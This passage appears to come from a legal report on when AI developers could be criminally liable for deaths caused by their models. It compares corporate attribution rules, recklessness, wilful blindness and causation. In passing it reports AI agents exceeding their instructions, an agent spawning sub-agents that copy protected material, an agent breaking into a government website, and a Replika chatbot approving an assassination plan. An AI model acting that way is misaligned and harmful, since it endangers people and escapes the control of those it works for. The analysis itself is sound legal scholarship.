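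The New York State Senate's *Criminal liability of corporations* contains the state's version. A high managerial agent is an officer, or someone with comparable authority over company policy or the supervision of staff. New York also makes it easier to convict companies of minor crimes, because any employee's act is enough for a misdemeanour, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. A company can also be guilty if it fails to perform a specific duty that the law places on companies, even if the failure is not traced to a senior person.

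In New York, a reckless killing is second-degree manslaughter, and a killing through criminal negligence is a lesser felony. The AI company is not guilty of manslaughter, because nobody was reckless. It could be guilty of criminally negligent homicide, but only if the manager's lapse was gross and he ranked high enough in the company. A vice-president who decides which models go on sale probably ranks high enough, but a team leader who signs off on one product's releases probably does not. If the manager was only a team leader, the company would be innocent even if he was guilty.

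Other states make conviction harder still. In Tennessee, senior people must have "knowingly" tolerated the crime, according to PocketLaw's *Corporate Liability*, so a reckless failure to stop it is not enough. Illinois requires them to have authorized, requested, commanded or performed it, and tolerating it does not count.

### The directing mind in the United Kingdom

English courts traditionally convicted a company of most serious crimes only if someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" was guilty. The leading case on this rule, called the identification doctrine, is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but an assistant put out full-price packets and the store manager did not notice. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords, then the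 UK's highest court, held that the store manager was too junior to be part of the company's directing mind, so he counted as another person and Tesco was not guilty.

The doctrine protects large companies best, because their top managers rarely deal with details. In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep, and his superiors assumed he had closed them. The manslaughter trial collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not show that anyone senior enough to be the company's directing mind was personally guilty. In 1994, a court convicted a small activity centre firm over the deaths of four teenagers on a canoe trip, because its managing director ran the firm himself.

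Even a chief executive may not qualify as someone whose guilt can be attributed to the company. In 2018, the High Court refused to revive fraud charges against Barclays over the money it had raised during the financial crisis. It found that the board had not given the executives involved full authority over the deals. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (Singh and Singh, 2025) adds that prosecutors may find no such person when a machine-learning system has produced a false statement without direct human input.

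The manager in the invented case is too junior to be the AI company's directing mind, so the company is not guilty, and he may be innocent too. The relevant crime for an individual in England is gross negligence manslaughter. In 2017 the Court of Appeal considered a very similar lapse by Honey Rose, an optometrist who had failed to look at images of a seven-year-old boy's eyes that showed signs of a fatal condition. He died five months later. The court quashed her conviction, holding that a jury must judge the risk of death by what she knew at the time, not by what she would have known if she had looked. The same rule would help the manager, who left the safety report unread, unless he already knew enough to make the risk of death obvious.

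### British and Australian reforms

Under a rule that took effect on December 26, 2023, a UK company is guilty of fraud, bribery or another listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within the authority of the job. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it, which includes many people who did not count under *Tesco*. The rule covers only conduct after it took effect, so courts have had little time to interpret it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, included a clause applying the same rule to all crimes.

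It would not help a prosecutor in the invented case, because it expands the group of people whose guilt counts as the company's, but one of them must still be guilty. The manager may run a substantial part of the business, but he has committed no crime on the reasoning in the optometrist's case.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removes that requirement. A company is guilty if the way it managed or organized its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care, one that fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management's conduct must be a substantial element of the breach. Jurors may consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the company encouraged the breach. Only organizations can commit the offence, and the fine has no upper limit.

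This statute fits the AI company best. A jury could convict the company if its leaders had never made anyone responsible for checking serious test results before a release, but it would probably be innocent if they had set up a sound system that one manager ignored. The Act applies wherever the company is based if the fatal injury happened in the UK, so a Californian developer could face charges over the deaths of customers injured there.

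The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 has been used mainly against small and medium-sized firms, and has led to only a few dozen convictions since it came into force in 2008. The first was in 2011, when Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings was fined £385,000 after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist. Prosecutors still find it hard to connect a death to the senior management of a large organization.

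A company can also be convicted of failing to prevent a crime. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors need no evidence that any director knew about the bribe. In 2017, Parliament created a similar offence for helping others to evade tax, and one for fraud has applied to large organizations since September 2025. In 2022, a British subsidiary of the mining and trading company Glencore pleaded guilty to seven bribery offences, two of them for failure to prevent, and a court ordered it to pay about £281 million. No equivalent offence covers deaths, so the AI company could not be convicted this way, but a developer could be if its sales staff lied to customers about a model's safety to win contracts.

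Australia's federal Criminal Code goes furthest in theory. Under it, a jury can find that a company intended, knew of or was reckless about a crime because its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or because it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes unwritten practices as well as formal policies. A separate provision allows the jury to combine the conduct of several employees to find negligence, which the Massachusetts court refused to do for recklessness. The provision mentions a failure to provide adequate systems for getting information to the people who need it.

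That describes the unread report almost exactly, but the Code's rules apply to federal crimes, and Australian states prosecute most homicides under their own law. If the federal parliament made it a crime to release a dangerous model negligently, the AI company could be guilty. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture provisions. The Australian Law Reform Commission, which reviewed corporate criminal law in 2020, noted that the courts had seldom considered them. Parliament had also excluded some major statutes from them, including much of financial services law.

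Two variations of the invented case show how these rules apply to different kinds of fault. In the first, the manager reads the report, understands the danger and approves the release anyway. In the second, the company's leaders don't know of any particular danger, but they have abolished the review of failed tests in order to meet launch dates, and nobody reads the report. The table shows whether the company would be guilty of manslaughter.

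| Rule | Manager reads the report and releases anyway | Leaders abolished the review |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee with authority (Massachusetts) | Guilty | Guilty only if a leader was personally reckless |
| High managerial agent (New York) | Guilty if he ranks high enough, or if someone who does recklessly tolerated it | Guilty only if a leader was personally reckless |
| Directing mind (*Tesco*) | Not guilty, unless he is among the few people who direct the company | Guilty only if one of those few people is guilty |
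| UK senior manager rule, applied to manslaughter | Guilty if he helps run a substantial part of the business | Guilty only if a senior manager is guilty |
| UK corporate manslaughter | Depends on how far senior management was at fault | Probably guilty |

The American rules work well against a bad decision by an identifiable person but badly against a company organized so that nobody learns about the danger. A leader who organized it that way on purpose could still be reckless.

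### When managers are guilty without knowing

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is one well-established way in American law to convict a manager who did not know about the offence. It makes a person guilty of certain offences against public health if he had the power to prevent them and failed to do so.

*United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) concerned a Buffalo firm that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The jury convicted the firm's president, Joseph Dotterweich, but not the firm. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, because the federal food and drug statute required no awareness of wrongdoing and he had a responsible share in the shipment. It reasoned that people who sell products that can endanger the public should carry the risk, since customers cannot protect themselves.

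The Court applied the doctrine to the president of a much larger company in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and Park said he had relied on subordinates to deal with the problem. The Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. A manager who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence, but having delegated the task is not enough.

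Penalties for executives can include prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company behind a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

If the invented company had sold a contaminated drug, the manager would be guilty of a misdemeanour whether or not he opened the report, because he had the power to stop the shipment. The chief executive might be guilty too, but the engineer would not be, because she had no power to stop it.

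The doctrine applies only where a statute creates an offence of this kind. Releasing a general-purpose model breaks no such statute, so the doctrine does not apply to the chatbot. Courts normally presume that a crime requires a guilty mind, and the main exceptions cover products such as food, drugs and medical devices. The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act also mention responsible corporate officers, but their main crimes require at least negligence. A company that sold AI software regulated as a medical device could come within the doctrine.

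California has a general law that comes closer, section 387 of its Penal Code. A company, or a manager with authority over product safety or testing, that knows of a serious hidden danger in a product must report it to the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees, or face prosecution. But the danger must fall within the powers of a listed agency, such as those that regulate food, cars, workplaces or nuclear plants, and none of them has general authority over AI models. The manager in the invented case would also argue that he did not know of the danger.

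Legislators could make it a misdemeanour to release a large AI model without completing a required safety test, whatever the manager knew. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues for strict liability offences, which require no guilty mind, for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. He sees them as an answer to the "many hands" problem, in which so many people and systems contribute to a harm that nobody is clearly responsible.

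### Why state attribution rules would matter most

Federal courts apply respondeat superior to federal crimes, but federal manslaughter law mainly covers places such as ships and federal land. If a chatbot's advice kills people at home, a state would have to bring the manslaughter case. A federal law that preempted state AI rules but left state criminal law in force would also leave in place state courts' rules for attributing crimes to companies.

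The result could therefore depend on where the victims lived. Suppose a mid-level product manager reads the warning and releases the model anyway, and one customer dies in Boston and another in Buffalo. Massachusetts could convict the company if the manager had authority over the release. New York could convict it of manslaughter only if he counted as a high managerial agent or someone of that rank had recklessly tolerated his decision. California, where PG&E later pleaded guilty to manslaughter over a wildfire, has no general statute like New York's and leaves the question largely to case law.

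Narrow attribution rules favour the biggest developers. In a start-up, the founder may approve every release, so a reckless release counts as the company's own act. In a company with thousands of employees, the same decision may fall to someone several levels below the officers. Prosecutors would then have to show that senior people tolerated it, using emails and meeting notes that the company holds.

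Companies are much easier to convict of the minor crimes that states might create to keep their AI rules in force. If Congress had enacted the House exemption for criminal penalties and New York had responded by making it a misdemeanour to knowingly fail to report a safety incident, any employee's offence could have made the company guilty. For some offences, the Model Penal Code gives the company a defence if the senior manager responsible for the subject took proper care to prevent the offence. In states with rules like New York's, it would therefore be easier to convict a company for an unreported incident than for a death.

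A state could change its attribution rules, but under the main federal drafts of 2026, a rule written only for AI developers might not count as general law and so might be preempted. A statute covering every kind of company, like the UK's corporate manslaughter act, would avoid that problem but be harder to pass, because hospitals, builders and carmakers would have as much reason to oppose it as AI companies would.

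## Whose guilty mind counts when an AI system causes the harm?

Most rules for attributing a serious crime to a company start from a person who intended the harm, knew it would happen or knowingly took the risk. When a chatbot gives a user fatal advice, nobody at the company chose those words, and the people who built the system may never have expected them.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the term Hard AI Crime for cases in which no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. They imagine a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. After training on students' online discussions of engineering projects, it orders radioactive material on the dark web and has it shipped to student housing, where students die. The programmers and the university had lawful aims and took reasonable care.

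When an AI system causes harm, prosecutors may turn to whichever human was closest to the harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the gap between an AI system's conduct and a human's guilty mind is narrower than it looks. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds, so on this view they can trace an AI system's conduct to the people who deployed it.

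A hypothetical case makes the theories easier to compare. A developer learns from testing that its model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. Some of these answers tell a patient to take a fatal dose of a painkiller, and others explain to a would-be poisoner how to avoid detection. At 50 million conversations a day, the developer should expect about 500 dangerous answers daily. It releases the model anyway, and people die.

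### The model as an innocent instrument

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, Hallevy (2010) argues that someone who programs or orders an AI system to steal is guilty of the theft. He calls this "perpetration via another", and the same reasoning applies when the go-between is a person. An adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty of the delivery, and the child is not. In an old English case that Krook retells, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she passed to their child. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of the murder.

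Krook extends the idea to people whom an AI agent hires. A terrorist might order an agent to prepare an attack, and the agent might pay one person to buy fertilizer, another to rent storage space and a third to find the location of a sporting event. If none of them knows the plan, they are innocent instruments too, and the terrorist is responsible for what they do.

The theory works well against criminal users, though prosecutors may not need it, since a court could treat the AI as a tool like a crowbar. But the theory requires the defendant to intend, or at least know, that the AI will produce the forbidden result. The hypothetical developer did not train its model to give answers that would poison anyone, and it spent money trying to prevent them.

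### Natural and probable consequences

Under a traditional rule, someone who helps with one crime is also guilty of any further crime his partner commits that was a natural and probable consequence of the first. Hallevy's second model adapts this rule to programmers and users who should have foreseen what their system would do, even if they planned no crime.

Abbott and Sarch find the label odd, because the traditional rule applies only to someone who already intended a crime. The rule would cover hackers who use an AI system to drain a fund and end up shutting down an electrical grid, but not if the grid failure was unforeseeable. They therefore suggest a new offence modelled on felony murder, under which a burglar can be guilty of murder if a startled homeowner has a fatal heart attack. Under the new offence, anyone who committed a crime with AI would be liable for the further harm it caused,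 foreseeable or not.

The hypothetical developer committed no initial crime that could support liability for a second. The traditional rule is also losing support. The Model Penal Code leaves it out, and in 2018 California's legislature barred prosecutors from using it to prove murder. Krook relies on a similar English rule to argue for convicting users whose AI agents commit a bigger crime than the users planned, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foreseeing a partner's further crime is now only evidence of intending it.

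### The company's systems as its mind

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, warned on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that automation would gradually immunize companies from liability. If a trader uses inside information, her employer is guilty through her. If a trading algorithm does the same thing, there is no guilty employee, so companies have a reason to automate before the technology is safe. He proposed that when a company gives an algorithm an employee's role, the law should treat the algorithm's conduct as if it were an employee's. His full article, *The Extended Corporate Mind*, draws on a philosophical thesis that minds can extend into the tools people think with, such as calculators.

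The proposal gives two very different results when applied to the invented developer. An employee who gave good medical advice 99,999 times and recommended a fatal dose once would look careless but probably not criminal. An employee who explained to a self-declared poisoner how to avoid detection would look like an accomplice. Under the federal rule that a company is liable even for employees who disobey instructions, the developer could be convicted over a single answer of the second kind, however good its safeguards were. For a company that gives 50 million answers a day, that comes close to liability without fault.

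Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, looks at the whole system instead of the single answer. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", a company reveals its state of mind through the systems, policies and practices it actually uses. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered a training college that had removed checks designed to keep unsuitable students from enrolling and taking on government loans. Two of the seven judges used reasoning like Bant's to find that the college had acted knowingly, and one of them, Justice Michelle Gordon, wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems".

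In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024), written for general readers, Bant credited this finding to the High Court as a whole. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), Bant more carefully described the endorsement as partial, with support from two judges and arguably from two more.

On this theory, a developer that removed a safety filter because it annoyed customers would show that it accepted the dangerous answers, while one that retrained its model after each such answer would show that it did not. The main objection is that the operators of every large system expect some results they do not want. A hospital knows that some patients will catch infections there, but it does not intend them. The college's case was also civil. An American criminal court would probably be reluctant to find that a company intended something no person in it intended, given the due process concerns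 that the Massachusetts court raised about adding up several employees' carelessness.

### Punishing the AI itself

Hallevy's third model is direct liability. If an AI system meets every element of an offence, he sees no reason not to convict it, since the law already convicts companies. Abbott and Sarch take the idea seriously. A conviction could express society's condemnation, and the threat of losing a valuable system might make its owners more careful. The sentence might be to deactivate or reprogram the system.

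Abbott and Sarch still advise against convicting AI systems. A court can convict only a legal person, so legislators would have to grant AI systems a form of legal personality, and Abbott and Sarch fear that systems given legal duties would gradually acquire rights as well. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have already passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Convicting the model would also do little to hold the hypothetical developer to account. Either the court would punish the software while the company went free, or the punishment would fall on the company without proof that it was at fault.

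### Reading fault from the design

Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework, "operational agency", that uses a system's behaviour as evidence about the people who made it. A court would examine how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, how it predicts consequences as a proxy for foresight, and what safety measures it has as a proxy for care. The court would then map how developers, deployers and users each contributed to the harm.

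In one of their examples, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for that. But if the developer had trained the system to find information by any available means, without any copyright check, those choices could help show what the developer foresaw.

The framework is more useful to a civil court than to a criminal one. A system's determination to reach a goal may be an accident of training, so it is weak evidence that any human wanted the result. Its five case studies cover tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust, and none is a homicide prosecution. The safety measures are the most useful evidence for a prosecutor, because people decide which ones to fund and usually leave records of why.

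### Recklessness and the 500 answers

Recklessness avoids much of the difficulty, because a prosecutor can focus on the decision to release the model rather than on what the model said. Under the Model Penal Code, the person who made that decision was reckless if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have acted in his situation.

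**Was the risk substantial?** Manslaughter concerns the risk of death, not just the risk of a dangerous answer. Suppose 1 in 10,000 dangerous answers leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened. That is about 18 deaths a year. The risk in a single conversation is one in a billion, about the same as the risk that driving 150 yards on an American road will kill someone.

The defence would present the risk per conversation, and the prosecution would present it per year. The prosecution has the better argument, because the executive made one decision that covered every conversation. A factory that ships a million bottles of contaminated medicine can't defend itself by saying that each bottle is probably harmless. Courts also set no minimum probability for a risk to count as substantial. In *People v. Hall* (2000), a skier flew off a bump and killed another skier. Colorado's Supreme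 Court held that a risk can be substantial even if death is much less likely than not, because the seriousness of the harm counts too.

If small risks add up in this way, though, almost anything done on a large scale carries a substantial risk of death, including running an airline or selling painkillers. Recklessness is the realistic charge against the developer, and it depends mostly on whether the risk was justified. With 18 deaths expected, the chance of a year without any is less than one in 80 million, and the Code counts practical certainty as knowledge, which would make the charge murder. But prosecutors do not charge a contractor with murder when a worker dies building a long tunnel, even if it was almost certain that someone would. The contractor doesn't know that any particular act will kill anyone, and people accept the risk for the sake of the tunnel.

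The risk should be weighed against the product's total value only if the developer had to choose between releasing the model as it was and not releasing it at all. Suppose the developer could have installed a filter that blocks nine in ten dangerous answers, but doing so would have delayed the release by two weeks and wrongly refused 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, or about 50,000 a day. Few jurors would think the developer was justified in avoiding the delay and the refusals if that meant 450 more dangerous answers a day and about 16 more deaths a year.

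If no such filter existed, the jury would have to weigh the 18 deaths against the model's benefits to its users. Some conversations might save lives, for example by persuading people with chest pain to call an ambulance. If the developer had good evidence that the model prevents more deaths than it causes, it would have a strong defence. A bare claim that people find the product useful would be much weaker. Juries can side with manufacturers even after fatal accidents. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over three young women who burned to death in a Pinto.

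**Did anyone consciously disregard the risk?** A person can know about a risk without disregarding it. An executive who read the test results, installed the best available filter, monitored how users fared and was ready to withdraw the model took the risk seriously, even if people still died. An executive who read the same results and wrote "ship it, we'll fix it next quarter" did not take it seriously. Whether releasing the model was a gross deviation would depend partly on what rival companies do. The developer will look ordinary if they release models with a similar failure rate, and reckless if they hold back any model that fails more than once in ten million conversations.

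### What a safety test proves

A safety evaluation is often the best evidence of knowledge, because it has a date, a numerical result and a list of recipients. Prosecutors still have to show that it measured the danger that caused the death, and that someone with authority over the release understood the result.

How precisely a developer can estimate the number of dangerous answers depends on the size of the test. If testers ran a million simulated conversations and found 10 dangerous answers, the true rate is probably between about 5 and 18 per million. At 50 million conversations a day, that means between 240 and 920 dangerous answers a day. The developer couldn't say exactly how many to expect, but it knew there would be hundreds.

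If testers ran only 10,000 conversations and found no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 15,000 dangerous answers a day. A manager who sincerely took the clean result as proof of safety would not be reckless, because he was unaware of the risk. If a statistician had warned him that the test was too small to show anything, he would struggle to claim that he was unaware.

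The test also has to resemble ordinary use. Specialists who spend a week trying to trick a model may get dangerous answers in one attempt out of ten, but that doesn't prove the model will endanger a patient who asks a simple question about a dose.

### Criminal negligence

A manager who never became aware of the risk could still be criminally negligent if his lapse was gross. This charge suits a developer that ran no serious tests. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that AI agents are unpredictable. Published incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so unpredictability is part of the risk a company should foresee. Their argument relies mainly on civil cases, in which it is enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

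Abbott and Sarch warn against carrying that reasoning too far in criminal law. If it were a crime to build a system that could foreseeably cause some serious harm, they write, most early developers of the internet would probably be guilty. Homicide law partly answers this concern, because the risk that the defendant should have noticed must be a risk of death. A company that gives an AI agent access to customers' bank accounts should foresee that the agent may lose their money, but it would be much harder to show that the company should have foreseen a death.

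Blycha and colleagues also point to California's case against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, following several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. A ruling on which safeguards were adequate could help later courts decide what a reasonable developer does. For now, the standard of care is hard to state because the industry is young and its practices change from one model to the next.

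### Wilful blindness

Some crimes require knowledge, and a manager might try to avoid knowing. The Supreme Court explained how far that can protect him in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. A Hong Kong company had copied all but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by SEB, a French firm, then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The Court borrowed the criminal doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, but not if he was only reckless.

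Suppose a state makes it a crime to knowingly release a model that gives expert help with chemical weapons. An engineer tells the head of safety that the new model will almost certainly fail the chemical weapons test, and the head of safety cancels the test so that there will be no result on file. A court could treat her as knowing what the test would have found. If she cancelled it to save money and thought the model would pass, she was not wilfully blind, though she may have been negligent.

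Prosecutors hardly need the doctrine for manslaughter, because someone who suspects a serious danger and goes ahead anyway is already reckless. It matters more for the minor offences that states might create, such as knowingly failing to report a safety incident. The table shows how the evidence would probably affect a charge over a death, assuming the person had authority over the release.

| What happened before the release | Likely state of mind |
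|---|---|
| He read the results and refused an affordable filter | Reckless |
| He read the results, installed the best filter and monitored use | Neither reckless nor negligent |
| He expected the model to fail and cancelled the test | Wilfully blind, and reckless |
| He trusted a clean result from a test that was far too small | Negligent, if the mistake was gross |
| Nobody thought of a danger that rivals routinely test for | Negligent, if the lapse was gross |

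In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) proposes widening what counts as a company's knowledge to reflect how easily and reliably the company could find a fact out. Each search method's score is its reliability multiplied by 1/(1 + c/r), where c is the cost of the search and r is a reference cost suited to the context. The company "knows" a fact if its highest-scoring method passes a threshold that depends on the legal standard.

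Suppose a developer's chat logs contain a pattern of overdoses, the reference cost is 10 hours and the threshold for knowledge is 0.7. If an AI search tool could find the pattern in one hour with 90% reliability, the score would be about 0.82, and the company would count as knowing about the pattern. If staff had to read the logs by hand for 200 hours to find it with the same reliability, the score would be about 0.04, and the company would not. Perrier suggests that failing to run a quick and cheap search could support a finding of wilful blindness.

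That would be a large step beyond *Global-Tech*. A manager who never suspected that the logs contained anything alarming did not believe it highly probable, even if he could have searched them quickly. Perrier's measure is a better guide to what a company should have known, which is a question of negligence. Using it to establish actual knowledge would also mean that a company legally knew thousands of new facts whenever it bought better software.

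### Aiding and abetting

When a user kills someone with a model's help, prosecutors might accuse the developer of aiding the crime. Under federal law, an accomplice must act to further the crime and intend to help bring it about. *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) was a case about a drug deal where someone fired a gun. The Supreme Court held that a participant aided the separate crime of using a gun in a drug deal only if he knew about the gun early enough to walk away, and that knowing drug deals are dangerous was not enough.

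*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) applied related principles to technology companies. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a civil law on aiding terrorism. The companies allegedly knew that the group used their services and that their algorithms recommended its videos. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

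Now suppose a man asks the invented developer's chatbot which poisons leave no trace, and then kills his wife. The chatbot did more than a video site does, because it composed an answer to his question. If a pharmacist had told him the same thing knowing why he asked, the pharmacist would very probably be an accomplice. In English courts, a little encouragement is enough to make someone an accomplice. Krook cites a Court of Appeal case for the point that if a man tells a husband he intends to kill the husband's wife, and the husband replies "oh goody", that is enough.

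Krook gives the real example of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to assassinate the Queen. It answered, "That's very wise." Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. A friend who gave that answer might have faced charges. But the chatbot had no intention that a court could recognize, and nobody at the company knew about the conversation.

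The developer's statistics don't solve this problem. Knowing that 500 dangerous answers go out each day is like knowing that terrorists use Twitter, because the company still knows nothing about the man or his wife. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if a moderator had read his messages, learned whom he meant to kill, and left his account open while the chatbot kept helping. Even then the law is uncertain. In *Rosemond*, the Court expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring what he will do with the gun.

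Some states have lesser offences that require a less culpable state of mind. In New York, a person is guilty of criminal facilitation if he believes it probable that he is helping someone who intends to commit a crime, provides the means or opportunity, and does help that person commit a felony. A prosecutor could argue that the developer believed it probable that some of its users were planning crimes. The developer would answer that the offence requires a belief about a particular user, and it would probably win unless someone at the company had noticed that user.

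### The user's own choice

Homicide also requires proof that the defendant caused the death. Prosecutors must first show that the victim would not have died without the defendant's conduct. The Supreme Court applied that test strictly in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man had died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and the Court overturned the part of the dealer's conviction that depended on the death because the man might have died without the heroin. If the poisoner had already found the same recipe on a website, the chatbot's answer may have made no difference.

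The user's decision can also break the causal link between the developer and the death. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult was not guilty of manslaughter, because the other man had freely chosen to inject it. But a patient who takes a fatal dose because a chatbot told her it was safe has not chosen to die, so her decision does not break the link.

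American courts are sometimes stricter with the person in the background. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had told her boyfriend over the phone to get back into a truck that was filling with carbon monoxide. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son shot and killed four students. An appeals court had ruled that the son's crime, although deliberate, was foreseeable enough for a jury to hold his parents responsible.

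Carter and the Crumbleys knew the person who acted. On the morning of the shooting, the Crumbleys had seen their son's drawing of a gun and a bleeding body. A developer usually knows only how often its system fails across millions of strangers, which makes a particular murder much harder to foresee. A user's suicide could be easier to foresee if a companion chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts for months and the company's own monitoring had repeatedly flagged him.

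The easiest homicide case against the hypothetical developer would therefore be that of the patient who trusted the wrong dose. State laws on frontier AI focus more on users who seek a model's help to build weapons or attack computer systems, and in those cases the user's intent is the developer's best defence.

### Endangerment and strict liability

Legislators could avoid the problem of causation by making it a crime to create the danger. The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that places or may place another person in danger of death or serious injury, and many states have a similar offence. A prosecutor could charge the developer's executive without tracing a death to any of the system's answers, but would still have to prove that the executive consciously disregarded the risk. Gervais and Nay favour a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences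 over trying to find a guilty mind in the machine.

The Code also makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly risk a catastrophe by using fire, explosives or other listed dangerous means, including poison gas and radioactive material. A developer whose model helped someone make poison gas would argue that it had used no gas itself, and the wording supports that argument.

Krook proposes strict liability for users as well as developers, so that someone who releases an AI agent despite a commonly known risk would be responsible for its crimes. Abbott and Sarch think strict criminal liability punishes innocent people and is justified only as a last resort, for unusually dangerous activities. Using AI may often be safer than not using it, as with self-driving cars that crash less often than human drivers.

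They prefer to have a "Responsible Person" for each AI system, normally its manufacturer or supplier if it is a commercial product. New statutes would set duties of supervision and care, and the Responsible Person would commit a crime by breaching them negligently or recklessly. If a company had to name an individual, it would have to choose an executive rather than leave a junior employee to take the blame. The hypothetical developer's chief executive could then face charges for approving a model without adequate tests, even if no court could connect the model's answers to a death.

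Under the main federal drafts of 2026, a general endangerment statute would survive, but a state offence written for AI developers might not.

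## What have prosecutors done when automated systems caused harm?

Courts have tested few of these theories of fault because prosecutors have seldom charged anyone over harm caused by an automated system. Most of the finished cases involve fully or partly self-driving cars, and no criminal court judged the software's design in any of them. Florida and France are now investigating the companies behind two chatbots, and in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. None of these three matters has yet led to a public charge against an AI developer.

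### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Police calculated that she had looked away from the road for about a third of the journey and that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

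The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, also found fault with Uber's choices. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her path each time. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. To avoid false alarms, they had also made it wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, and they had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash and found that its system would have prevented 17. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

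Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, warned executives and lawyers by email that the cars were routinely having accidents and that some drivers seemed poorly trained. Prosecutors could have begun building a recklessness case against the company from that email and those design choices.

Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Maricopa County's prosecutors had once worked with the company on a road safety campaign, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In March 2019 she wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Arizona's attribution rule may explain the decision. Like New York's, it generally makes a company guilty of a felony such as manslaughter only if the guilt extends to a director or senior manager. Miller's general warning about accidents, sent less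 than a week before the crash, would not have proved that anyone at that level knew the software could fail to recognize a woman with a bicycle.

The case went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. Her lawyers blamed Uber's design and said she had only been listening to the show while she checked messages on a work phone. No trial jury considered that defence, because she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

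### A Tesla driver in California

On December 29, 2019, a Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Tesla was on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it.

Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony case in the United States against a driver using a widely sold system of this kind. A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel. The car's data showed that Aziz Riad had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

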